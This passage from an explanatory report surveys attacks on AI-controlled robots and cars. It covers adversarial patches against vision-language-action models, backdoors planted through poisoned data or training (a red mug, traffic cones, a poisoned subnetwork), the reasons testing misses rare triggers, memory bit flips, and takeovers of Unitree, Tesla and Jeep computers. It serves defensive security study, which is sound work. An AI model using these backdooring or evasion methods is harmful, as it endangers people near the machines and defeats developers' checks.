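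Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, describes a demonstration at the robotics conference IROS 2026 in which a robot used a knife to attack a stand-in for a human hand after a single trigger word. The researchers had planted this behaviour, known as a backdoor, by altering a small part of the training data, so an outsider could not have caused it just by speaking to an untampered robot. Koetsier reports a success rate of nearly 100% across various robot models but does not give the number of trials.

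### Patterns that disrupt a robot arm

An attacker can interfere with a VLA without words, by placing a printed pattern in the camera's view. For a robot arm, a VLA typically outputs seven numbers at each step: three changes in position, three changes in rotation and the state of the gripper. To carry out an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", the model has to connect "bowl" with the right part of the picture. The pattern changes the vectors that the vision encoder produces, which can weaken this connection and send the arm in the wrong direction. The next picture shows the arm in the wrong place, and the model has to correct the error while the pattern is still in view.

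Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, target this connection directly. They compare the vector pᵢ for each piece of the picture with the vector wⱼ for each word of the instruction, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack looks for a patch that increases

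average over i and j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

where pᵢ′ is the vector after the patch appears in the picture. A second part of the calculation pushes the picture's vectors away from their normal values. The attacker needs the parameters of the encoders but not those of the larger language model that selects the movements.

The researchers tested the patch, which covered 5% of the picture, in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of robot tasks. The table shows how often OpenVLA, an open VLA with one camera, failed its tasks. The last two columns are for the same model after the researchers retrained its vision encoder as a defence.

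| Task group | No patch | Random pattern | Calculated patch | Retrained, no patch | Retrained, calculated patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 34.8% | 100% | 17.9% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 39.2% | 100% | 17.3% | 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 37.9% | 100% | 22.8% | 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% | 74.9% | 100% | 49.0% | 91.2% |

Even a random pattern raised the average failure rate from 25% to 47%, so some of the damage comes from adding an unfamiliar object to the scene, which could happen by accident. The calculated patch did far more harm. Measurements showed that it drew the model's attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes) away from the robot's arm and the objects it was supposed to handle.

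The calculated patches look a little like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA's vision encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm fills much of almost every training picture. Another model, π0, also uses a camera on the arm's wrist, and its training included wrist-camera pictures from the start. Its failure rate rose by an average of 31 percentage points under attack, compared with 75 for OpenVLA. But the researchers had to apply a separate patch to each camera's picture, and did not reproduce how one real object would look to both cameras.

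An attacker may not be able to watch the robot complete its task before designing the patch. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assumed that the attacker sees only the first few frames. "Partially observable" refers to this limit on the attacker's knowledge, and the patch is fully visible. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention is highest, then optimises it to draw attention away from the named objects and make the arm's path bend sharply.

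After observing 30 frames of tasks that could last between 220 and 520 steps, the attack caused OpenVLA to fail 81% of the time on average in LIBERO. Earlier attacks with the same limited view averaged less than 60%. The 81% includes tasks that OpenVLA would have failed without the patch. Blurring or compressing the images before the model processed them left the failure rate at about 80%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, with a real robot arm. In 50 trials for each task and condition, the patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. This is stronger evidence than the simulations, but the patch faced the camera almost directly, and the attacker needs internal information about the model, such as its attention maps.

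Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a ball with a 3-centimetre radius and a calculated pattern on its surface, which doesn't have to face a particular way. They designed the pattern without access to the models' parameters. They ran the robot with two slightly different patterns, adjusted the pattern towards the more damaging one, and repeated this hundreds of times. This procedure favoured patterns that made the robot fail, leave its normal path or keep changing direction.

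In simulation, the ball reduced the average success rate of two VLAs, π0 and RDT, by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points across 13 tasks. On a tidy table, π0's success rate fell from about 75% to 36%. With clutter and changing light, both models' success rates fell from about a third to about 2%. When only one camera could see the ball, the drop was 14 to 19 points.

The team then 3D-printed the ball and tested it on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. RDT's average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. The paper also gives figures of 81.4% and 82.2% for the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot, but its account of the physical tests wrongly describes them as drops in success.

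Yang and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary ball, and Wang and colleagues report none with an ordinary print in their physical test. Given how much a random pattern disrupted OpenVLA, the physical results can't show how much of the effect came from the calculated pattern. This may not matter much to someone running a warehouse robot, since a robot that fails when a strange ball appears on the table is unreliable whoever put the ball there.

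These patches and balls make the robot miss, drop things or move erratically, rather than do something the attacker has chosen. These errors can still injure a person nearby, but they give the attacker less control than a sign that a robot's language model follows.

### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues' defence, adversarial fine-tuning, continues the training of the vision encoder with pictures that contain attack patches. The aim is to make the encoder produce nearly the same vectors whether or not a patch is present:

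minimise over V: average of ½ ‖V(x) − V₀(x)‖² + ½ ‖V(x + δ) − V₀(x)‖²

V₀ is the original encoder, V is the retrained one, x is a normal picture and x + δ is the same picture with a patch. The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of vectors. The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on normal pictures, and the second reduces the influence of the patch. During training, the researchers repeatedly start again with a new random patch so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern. They don't need to retrain the language model, because the new encoder's vectors stay close to the original encoder's.

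Retraining the encoder reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under the researchers' attack from 100% to 66%, and raised it by only about 1.6 percentage points when there was no attack. Random patterns lost nearly all their effect, so the method is useful even where nobody is attacking the robot. The retrained encoder also reduced failures under two older attacks not used in the training, by 19 and 36 points.

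A robot that fails two-thirds of its tasks under attack is still not fit for work near people. Failure rates ranged from 39% on the spatial tasks to 91% on the long tasks, where the patch had more time to interfere. All these tests took place in simulation. An attacker who obtained the retrained encoder could calculate a new patch against it, and the defence would need to withstand that as well.

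## Models tampered with before or during use

Whoever trains a model largely determines what it responds to. Xu and colleagues retrained a robot's vision encoder to weaken the effect of a printed patch. A dishonest trainer can use a similar method to plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail whenever a chosen object, called the trigger, comes into view. The trigger can be as ordinary as a mug, and the attacker finishes the technical work long before the machine encounters it.

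### From training data to the onboard chip

Many people contribute to a driving or robot model before it reaches a machine. Developers buy images and labels from outside suppliers, start from models that other people have published, and sometimes pay another company to do the training.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and labelling | The images, or the labels that describe them | A data supplier or labelling contractor |
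| Training | The training code, the loss or the parameters | An insider, an outside training service, or malware on the training servers |
| Download | The whole model file | Anyone who can publish or replace a model in a public library |
| Fine-tuning | The examples that adapt the model to a new task | The same people as in data collection and training |
| Deployment | The file installed on the machine | An intruder in the machine or in its update service |
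| Use | The parameters in the chip's memory | A program running on the same computer |

Data poisoning, or altering training data to change a model's behaviour, needs no access to the model because the victim does the training. Someone who controls the training itself can plant a backdoor more precisely. Tampering during deployment or use requires a way into the machine, but it avoids every test the developer ran beforehand.

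### Two measures of a backdoor

A backdoor has to score well on two measures:

ordinary accuracy = share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly

attack success = share of inputs with the trigger that give the attacker's result

If tampering makes a model fail everywhere, the developer will find out in the first test. *BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoors in robot models, shows how easily an attacker can end up with such a model. In its tests, two conventional poisoning methods cut the robot's success rate to zero whether or not the trigger was present, so neither produced a backdoor.

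Measuring an attack's success also requires comparing the tampered model with an untampered one given the same trigger, because even a random pattern disrupted OpenVLA in Xu and colleagues' tests.

### Two traffic cones that move the lane

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two traffic cones as a trigger. The cones sit close together in the next lane, near the boundary, one upright and the other on its side. Road crews and passengers would hardly notice them, but the team found no such arrangement in common driving datasets.

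The attacker in this study is a data or labelling supplier who can alter a few images but doesn't control the training or know which kind of lane detector the customer will use. The team inserted the cones into up to 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public dataset (less than 3%) and changed the labels so that the lane boundary bent the wrong way. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs on the data.

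The table shows the average angle, in degrees, between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. The team tested each model on 50 images without cones and the same 50 with cones.

| Lane detector | Backdoored, no cones | Untampered, cones | Backdoored with 20 images, cones | Backdoored with 100 images, cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8 | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 |
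| LaneATT | 0.6 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 |

Poisoning 20 training images, about one in 180, did nearly as much damage as poisoning 100. A car that travels 10 metres at 20 degrees to its lane ends up 3.4 metres to one side, roughly a lane's width. Han and colleagues also report a success rate of about 96%, but they argue that success rates are a poor measure for lane detection because two attacks with the same rate can send a car in very different directions.

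Someone who checks the labels could spot a boundary that bends the wrong way, so the team also developed a version in which images and labels appear to match. It exploits the fact that developers shrink images before training. A shrinking function may calculate each new pixel from only a few of the original ones, and an attacker who changes just those pixels can hide a second picture in the first. The attacker looks for an image z that minimises

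‖z − a‖ + ‖shrink(z) − b‖

where a is an ordinary picture of a right-hand bend and b is a small picture of a left-hand bend with the cones. At full size, z looks like a, and its label correctly describes a right-hand bend. After shrinking, the model learns from a left-hand bend with cones, labelled as a right-hand one. The attacker has to know the shrinking function, but most of the 21 open-source lane detectors the team checked used one of two common types. These backdoors shifted the direction by 21 to 35 degrees on average.

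The team tried the attack on two physical vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The small vehicle's lane detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. Physical tests like these are stronger evidence than most backdoor research offers, although the team describes individual runs rather than a success rate over many trials. The vehicle had no second source, such as a map, to check its lane detector against.

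Cones in a fixed arrangement look different from every angle, which limits where the trigger works. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced them with shapeless spots that resemble mud on the road or the lens. Their attack's success rate was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. But mud is common, so real mud might activate the backdoor by accident, which would make it easier to discover and could cause a crash that nobody had planned.

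### A mug that disables a robot arm

The attacker in *BadVLA* is an outside company that a customer has asked to train a public VLA. This role gives the company much more control than a labelling contractor has. The company plants a backdoor in two stages.

The first stage retrains only the perception module, which turns camera images into vectors:

minimise over f: average of ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² − α × average of ‖f(x with trigger) − f(x)‖²

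Here f₀ is the original module, f is the retrained one, x is an ordinary image and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary images as they were. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the vectors for images with the trigger as far away as possible, whereas Xu and colleagues' defence pulled the equivalent vectors together. In the tests, the cosine between the two sets of vectors fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

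In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data. The rest therefore learns to handle ordinary vectors well, but not the strange ones that the trigger produces.

The researchers tested variants of OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the trigger was a red mug.

| Task group | Untampered, mug in view | Backdoored, no mug | Backdoored, mug in view |
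|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Object | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Goal | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Long | 93.3% | 96.7% | 0% |

The mug barely affected the untampered model, so the backdoor caused nearly all the failures. A red stick and a block of pixels worked about as well as the mug as triggers, and heavy image compression did not weaken the effect much. The attack also worked on a second model, SpatialVLA, but the success rates reported for that model are all multiples of ten, which suggests very few trials.

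A customer might try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data for a new task. *BadVLA* tested this with 12 combinations of old and new task groups, and the lowest attack score afterwards was 71.2%. The paper's attack score falls when the model does worse on ordinary inputs, as it did in that case, and the figures imply that the trigger still made the robot fail every task.

The arm starts normally, but the mug makes it drift off its path and miss the object, much as the adversarial patches described earlier do. All the *BadVLA* tests ran in simulation, and they leave open whether a backdoor can produce a movement the attacker has chosen. The knife demonstration at IROS 2026 suggests that it can, though the published account is much less detailed.

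### A backdoor in one of many subnetworks

Some models change size while they run. A supernet contains up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks that share one set of parameters. A car could use a large, slow subnetwork when driving carefully through a storm and a small, fast one on a clear day, without loading a new model.

Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, planted a backdoor that works in only one chosen subnetwork or a small group of them. This is difficult because the parameters are shared. When the team poisoned a supernet in the usual way, the backdoor worked in practically every subnetwork, so a test of any one of them would have revealed it. Their method instead minimises

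distance × L(other) + 3 × L(target)

L(target) is the loss when the target subnetwork fails to give the attacker's answer to an image containing the trigger. L(other) is the loss when a randomly selected subnetwork fails to give the correct answer to the same image. The distance measures how much the two subnetworks differ, for instance in how much computation they need. Training therefore gives the most protection to subnetworks that differ most from the target, while similar ones may pick up some of the backdoor.

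The paper's headline figure for attack success is about 99%, but the average across the 24 combinations of model, dataset and target in its main results was 96%, with a range of 75.0% to 99.9%. The 12 combinations that used traffic signs averaged 94%. In untargeted subnetworks, success usually stayed close to the rate of random guessing, although it reached 72.3% in one case.

The other widely quoted figure is a 66-fold increase in the effort needed to detect the attack. In the paper, this is an average over 12 versions of the attack, though El Periódico Mediterráneo's *Vehículos autónomos* reports it as a maximum. Oygenblik and colleagues tested 1,000 subnetworks in each version and counted those with noticeably high attack success. They found only four in the best-hidden version, so an investigator would need to test 250 subnetworks on average to find one, compared with 15 in the worst-hidden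 version. A few high values raise the average, and the median is only about 30.

Even 250 tests is little work for a car company. The company could also skip random sampling and test every subnetwork its cars select, since a backdoor in an unused subnetwork is harmless. However, the team knew the trigger when it measured attack success. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger has to find it or detect its traces in each subnetwork, and might fail even when testing the subnetwork with the backdoor.

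The attacker needs considerable access. Oygenblik and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the supernet's architecture and the code that selects subnetworks, and who can alter the supernet's training. The attacker might publish a poisoned supernet for others to download, work for the developer, or have malware on the training servers. The experiments used small photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects, with a coloured square as the trigger, and no real or simulated vehicle acted on the results. The paper does not support El Periódico Mediterráneo's claim that criminals could use the flaw to take control of cars and change their destinations.

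### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every million test scenes. If a developer tests the model on N scenes chosen at random, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

If each test scene independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a set of 100,000 scenes will miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of including it at least once would take about three million scenes.

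Even if the trigger appears once in testing, the developer may not recognise it. A model that is right in 99% of scenes makes about 1,000 ordinary mistakes in 100,000 tests, so a single failure beside a pair of cones will look like another ordinary mistake. To discover the tampering, the developer would have to notice the cones, suspect that they caused the failure, and test them again.

A backdoor of the VillainNet kind activates only if the trigger appears while the car is using the poisoned subnetwork. If the car uses that subnetwork 1% of the time, and the trigger appears independently in one scene out of a million, the two coincide in one scene out of 100 million. In that case, 100,000 random tests miss the backdoor 99.9% of the time.

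These calculations probably overstate the chance that testing will find the trigger, because the attacker chooses it. Han and colleagues chose theirs partly because it was missing from common datasets, so testing on any number of images from those datasets would never reveal it. But on the road, the attacker can put the cones out whenever a target is due to pass.

### Changing the model on the machine

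An attacker who gains access to the onboard computer can tamper with a model that was clean when it was installed. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to replace a very narrow part of a trained network, often a single neuron in each layer, with a tiny network that detects the backdoor's trigger. The attacker can train the tiny network in advance and reuse it against any model with the same architecture. The study tested the attack on image and face classifiers and assumed that the attacker could already run commands on the computer.

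A cruder method changes single bits in memory. Many models store each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) as a 16-bit number, with one bit s for the sign, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m:

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0. If the last bit of the fraction flips, the weight barely changes, to 0.5005. But if the highest bit of the exponent flips, e rises from 14 to 30 and the weight becomes 32,768, which can overwhelm everything else the layer calculates. With 8-bit whole numbers, which many onboard chips use to save time and power, a flip can change a weight by at most half the available range, so one flip usually does less harm.

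An attacker may be able to flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to produce it on a graphics processor. They caused eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in the exponent of a weight reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

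This Rowhammer attack destroys the model's accuracy instead of adding a trigger, so the failure would be obvious, although on a moving car it could be noticed too late. The attacker's program must also run on the same graphics processor as the model. Cloud customers sometimes share a processor with strangers, but a robotaxi has no reason to run a stranger's program. Many car and robot computers also use a different type of memory from the A6000, so the results on that processor do not carry over directly. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated Rowhammer altering a driving or robot model on the machine's own hardware. An intruder with root access would not need Rowhammer, since they could overwrite the model directly.

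### What signatures, records and inspection can detect

A developer can sign a model much as the Galileo satellite system signs its navigation data. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the model file, and the developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before loading the model, the machine recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the file if the result differs from the signed one. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so this check reliably detects a model that somebody replaced or altered after signing, as long as the key and the checking software are safe.

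The signature does not show that the model behaves well. If Han and colleagues' cone images were in the training data, the developer would unknowingly sign a backdoored model and every car would accept it. A check at loading time also misses later changes in memory. Repeating the check while the machine runs can catch those changes, and error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips.

Provenance records cover the earlier stages, listing who supplied each batch of images, who labelled it, which published model the developer started from and what code was used for training. If investigators find one poisoned image, they can use the records to find the rest of that supplier's work and every model trained on it. But an accurate record can still describe poisoned data, because it doesn't establish whether the labels are correct.

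Inspecting the data can expose wrong labels, but a spot check can easily miss a small number of them. If 20 of 3,626 images are poisoned and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all 20 is about 57%. Even a full review of the images at normal size would not catch the version of the attack with matching labels. Reviewers would have to look at the images after shrinking, and Han and colleagues suggest that software could compare each image before and after it is shrunk.

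Inspecting the finished model is harder. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method, searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier choose one particular class, but a lane detector outputs points along a line, so it has no classes to search. Han and colleagues also tried removing the least active neurons. The backdoor still worked after they removed a few, and removing more ruined the lane detection as well.

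## Taking over the onboard computer

Checks on a model's training data and parameters can't protect a machine once an intruder controls the computer that runs the model. Root access, or full administrative control, lets the intruder read and change almost everything on that computer. Incoming camera images and outgoing movement commands both pass through its memory, so the intruder can change what the machine does without finding any weakness in its AI.

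### What an intruder can do with a flawless model

In simplified form, the onboard computer calculates

command = C( M( D(s) ) )

where s is the signal from the sensors, D is the software that reads them, M is the model, and C is the code that turns the model's output into commands for the brakes or motors. Testing M thoroughly gives no assurance about D or C, and root access lets an intruder rewrite all three.

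Suppose an intruder has root access to the robotaxi that has to brake for a cyclist. By changing D, the intruder could feed the model a recording of the same street without the cyclist, and even a flawless model would detect no cyclist. An attacker at the roadside would have to aim at both the camera and the lidar and match the two false signals to within milliseconds, whereas an intruder inside the computer can replace both sets of data in memory.

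Changing the commands is easier still, because the intruder doesn't need realistic sensor data. The intruder discards the model's output and sends other commands instead, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they replaced the steering target in their research cars. The intruder could also replace the model with one that has a backdoor, which takes more preparation but is harder to notice.

The people who supervise the machine often depend on the same computer. An intruder can drop a remote operator's commands while sending back old video and normal status reports, so the operator may not realise anything is wrong. If the emergency stop is only a software message to that computer, the intruder can drop it too.

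### What a separate safety controller prevents

Many industrial machines have a second, much simpler computer that can cut the motors' power or apply the brakes by itself. This safety controller runs a short, fixed program and often has its own sensor. The table covers the case where the intruder has root access to the main computer but not to the safety controller.

| What the intruder does | What the safety controller can prevent | What remains possible |
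|---|---|---|
| Feeds the model false data | Collisions with obstacles that the controller's own sensor detects | Wrong turns and other errors within its limits |
| Replaces the model or ignores its output | Movement beyond set limits on speed, force or area | Harmful movement within those limits |
| Commands the motors directly | The same, if the controller can cut the power | Harmful movement within those limits |
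| Blocks the operator | Continued movement, if the operator's device sends the controller a regular signal and the controller stops the machine when the signal ends | Stopping the machine whenever the intruder likes |
| Disables the software stop | Loss of the stop, if the button is wired to the controller | Nothing further, if the wiring is sound |
| Copies video or sound | Nothing | Spying on people nearby |

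A safety controller usually has no information about what the machine is meant to do. It can keep a robot arm below a certain speed, but it can't distinguish an arm handing someone a tool from one slowly pushing the tool into them.

The limits also have to be consistent with each other. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, travels 0.3 metres before it brakes and 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.05 metres to stop. A safety controller that stops the robot when anything comes within 1.2 metres is enough at that speed. If an intruder raises the speed to 2.5 metres a second, the robot needs almost 2.6 metres to stop and will still be moving at about 2 metres a second when it hits a person. The controller has to measure and limit the speed as well as the distance.

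A separate controller is not necessarily secure either. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276*, a record in a public database of security flaws, describes mobile robots from the Danish company MiR whose safety controller still had its default password, which anyone could look up in a manual. An attacker could load an altered program that disabled the emergency stop for objects too close to the robot. The robot would still have used its laser scanner to navigate, so it would have driven normally until it needed to make an emergency stop.

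### Stopping a car, a drone or a walking robot

Cutting the power works well for a factory arm, because brakes in its joints can hold it in place, but a car that stops dead in a motorway lane may cause a crash. A car's backup computer therefore has to steer it safely to the roadside, which requires some perception. That makes the backup complex and gives an attacker more software to target. An intruder who controls a Waymo car's main computer could also make it keep reporting normal operation, so that the backup never takes over.

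A hovering drone has no safe state without power. If its motors stop at a height of 60 metres, it falls for

√(2 × 60 / 9.8) = 3.5 seconds

and reaches about 34 metres a second, or 123 km/h, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 15 metres a second, it comes down about 50 metres further on. A safety controller that can only cut the power has to choose between this fall and letting the intruder fly on. Landing the drone would require separate motion sensors and flight software, in effect a second autopilot, which adds weight and cost.

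Small drones often run stabilisation and navigation on one board. An intruder who controls that board controls the motors and how the drone responds to emergencies. For example, if the drone flies home when it loses its radio link, the intruder can change the stored home position and then jam the link to send the drone there.

Legged robots need continuous control too. A four-legged robot can sit down if its balance software still works, but a humanoid that loses power on a staircase collapses, perhaps onto someone. A collapse is still usually better than letting an attacker steer the robot, so a button that cuts power to the motors is a sensible minimum for a machine that works near people.

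### From a Jeep's radio link to its brakes

The best-known takeover of a car, which Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek described in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), involved no AI. The entertainment system in their Jeep Cherokee was connected to a mobile phone network, and one of its services accepted commands from elsewhere on that network without a password. This let them control the entertainment computer from many miles away.

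The entertainment computer could not send messages to the brakes or the steering, but a second chip beside it could, because that chip was connected to the car's internal network, the CAN bus. The entertainment computer could update the second chip's software, and the chip did not check whether an update was genuine. Miller and Valasek installed their own version and used it to send messages on the CAN bus. Messages on this network carry no proof of who sent them, so the brake and steering units could not tell these from real ones.

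In July 2015, the two men cut the Jeep's acceleration on a motorway in St Louis while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist, was driving. At low speed they could also disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was reversing at low speed, because they used the automatic parking function, and the steering unit accepted its commands only under those conditions.

The phone company, Sprint, blocked the route through its network, which protected the cars without their owners having to do anything. In the recall that followed, Fiat Chrysler sent owners a software update on a USB stick.

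The limits inside the Jeep's brake and steering units worked somewhat like a safety controller, but a robotaxi can't rely on the same limits. Its driving computer has to steer and brake at every speed, so the steering and brake units have to accept those commands, even from an intruder who controls the computer. Limits on how sharply the car may turn at a given speed would still help.

### The keys inside Tesla's driving computer

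An attack on the hardware may be slower and affect only one car, but it can reveal what the manufacturer tried to keep secret. In December 2023, Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of TU Berlin presented *Back in the Driver's Seat* at the Chaos Communication Congress. They had gained root access to the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot.

They used voltage glitching. When such a computer starts, it checks that its software carries the manufacturer's signature. A very short drop in the supply voltage at the right moment can make the processor skip or miscalculate a step, so it continues as if the check had succeeded. An attacker can find the right moment by trying repeatedly.

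The team could then copy code, user data and cryptographic keys from the computer. One key was unique to the machine and identified it to Tesla's servers. Anyone who copies a driving model this way becomes a white-box attacker. An attacker with the unique key might also be able to impersonate that computer to Tesla, but not the computers in other Teslas.

The team needed physical access to the computer and did not take over a moving car. The researchers also noted that crash investigators could use the same kind of access to recover camera and sensor recordings that Tesla's protections keep from outsiders. Protections against copying the model can therefore also prevent independent experts from examining it.

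### Two routes into Unitree's robot dog

Consumer robots are much easier targets than cars. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, received a Unitree Go2 robot dog on 24 October 2025 and found a way to get root access two days later. They had help from hobbyists, who had already published tools for opening up the robot's software.

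Owners of the Go2 robot dog can program it by arranging blocks in a phone app. The robot turns the blocks into an ordinary program and runs it. The service that runs these programs had root access. On the older firmware, any device on the same network could send the service a program without logging in, because the robot's internal messaging system did not check the sender.

When the researchers told Unitree, the company asked them to try the attack on newer firmware. It no longer worked, because Unitree had hidden the relevant message channels. Hiding them did little, however, because the service behind them still ran any program with full privileges. On the same day, the researchers found another route to it through a database of ready-made action blocks stored in the phone app.

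Both attacks plant a program that starts when someone presses a chosen combination of buttons on the robot's handheld controller. The attacker therefore keeps access after the first intrusion, and the robot behaves normally until someone presses those buttons.

Laflamme praises Unitree's security team for its prompt replies, although somebody leaked his confidential report outside the company and it briefly appeared on X. Unitree opened a formal channel for reporting flaws in November 2025. It issued firmware V1.1.13 in February 2026 to close the second route and tightened its review of programs that users share. The first route will probably stay open in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching, because of those customers' requirements.

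### A humanoid that could infect its neighbour

In August 2026 Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access, this time on the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), both give an attacker access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. The attacker can use one from a nearby network and the other from within Bluetooth range.

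The Bluetooth route exploited several mistakes. The robot accepted a first message from any device without pairing. The next steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service would send it to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the account owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the software that connects the robot to Wi-Fi. That software did not limit the length of some incoming data, so excess data could overwrite other parts of its memory and let the attacker run code as root.

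A compromised G1 could use its own Bluetooth radio to attack other G1s in range. Laflamme describes the attack as wormable, meaning that it could copy itself from robot to robot, but he tested this only on two robots in one room, which demonstrates a single transmission. An outbreak would die out if each infected robot infected fewer than one other on average. This would probably happen in most places because G1s are rare, but a laboratory or warehouse with dozens of them could be an exception.

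Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication. The check blocks the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated, so an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not verify which firmware version fixed the flaws on the robot itself. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this. Unitree paid him $6,700 in rewards.

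### DarkNavy's takeover by voice

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Qu Shipei of DarkNavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over a Unitree humanoid robot in about a minute. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and it stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist.

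DarkNavy first gained control of the robot remotely, then bypassed the official controller to operate the motors directly. The robot's usual AI took no part in this second step, so training it better would not have stopped the punch.

Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes press reports that DarkNavy hijacked a humanoid robot by voice alone. That robot then used short-range radio to take over a second robot that was not connected to any network. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* places the demonstrations at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Qiao's account of the takeover does not mention a voice command, so it is unclear how much of the attack depended on speech. If speech did lead to control of the motors, the attack went well beyond most of the prompt injections described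 earlier.

Qiao reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but that Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not done so by December. DarkNavy had also taken control of one of Deep Robotics' four-legged robots in an hour.

Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, gives Qiao a plausible reason for these weaknesses. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in the year before, often with remote login and direct motor control left on for developers. Carmakers usually switch such functions off before selling a car, but a university that buys a robot to study walking needs direct access to its motors. The danger arises when the same robot is later used among the public with those settings unchanged.

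### Ghost Robotics and Universal Robots

An attacker doesn't always need root access. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot whose buyers include armed forces. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app.

The first lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a password, watch its cameras, make it walk and send commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets an attacker with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the real operator is still connected. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. The operator could not then use the app to stop the robot and would need a stop control that works without the app.

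INCIBE had already published flaws in an older version. According to its *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an attacker could record messages between the robot and its control tablet, imitate them and gain full control, because the messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated. Their format was based on MAVLink, a well-documented protocol that many drones also use. The app also contained encrypted login details for the robot. Both advisories state that nobody has reported a solution, so owners are left to protect the network around the robot.

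Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work beside people, published a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that controls the arms, as *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) (a CVE number identifies a published security flaw). One of the software's services passed incoming text to the operating system without removing characters that have a special meaning there, so an attacker could add their own commands without logging in. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, and Universal Robots had a fix ready in version 5.25.1 when it published the flaw.

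The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale, but attackers can use it only if the service is switched on and reachable over the network. Universal Robots points out that company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet, but an infected office computer on the same network as the arm is already behind the firewall. The company advises customers who can't update at once to isolate the robot, switch the service off or restrict it to trusted computers. Its advisory does not cover whether an intruder could also change the arm's safety limits, which is the main concern for anyone standing next to it.

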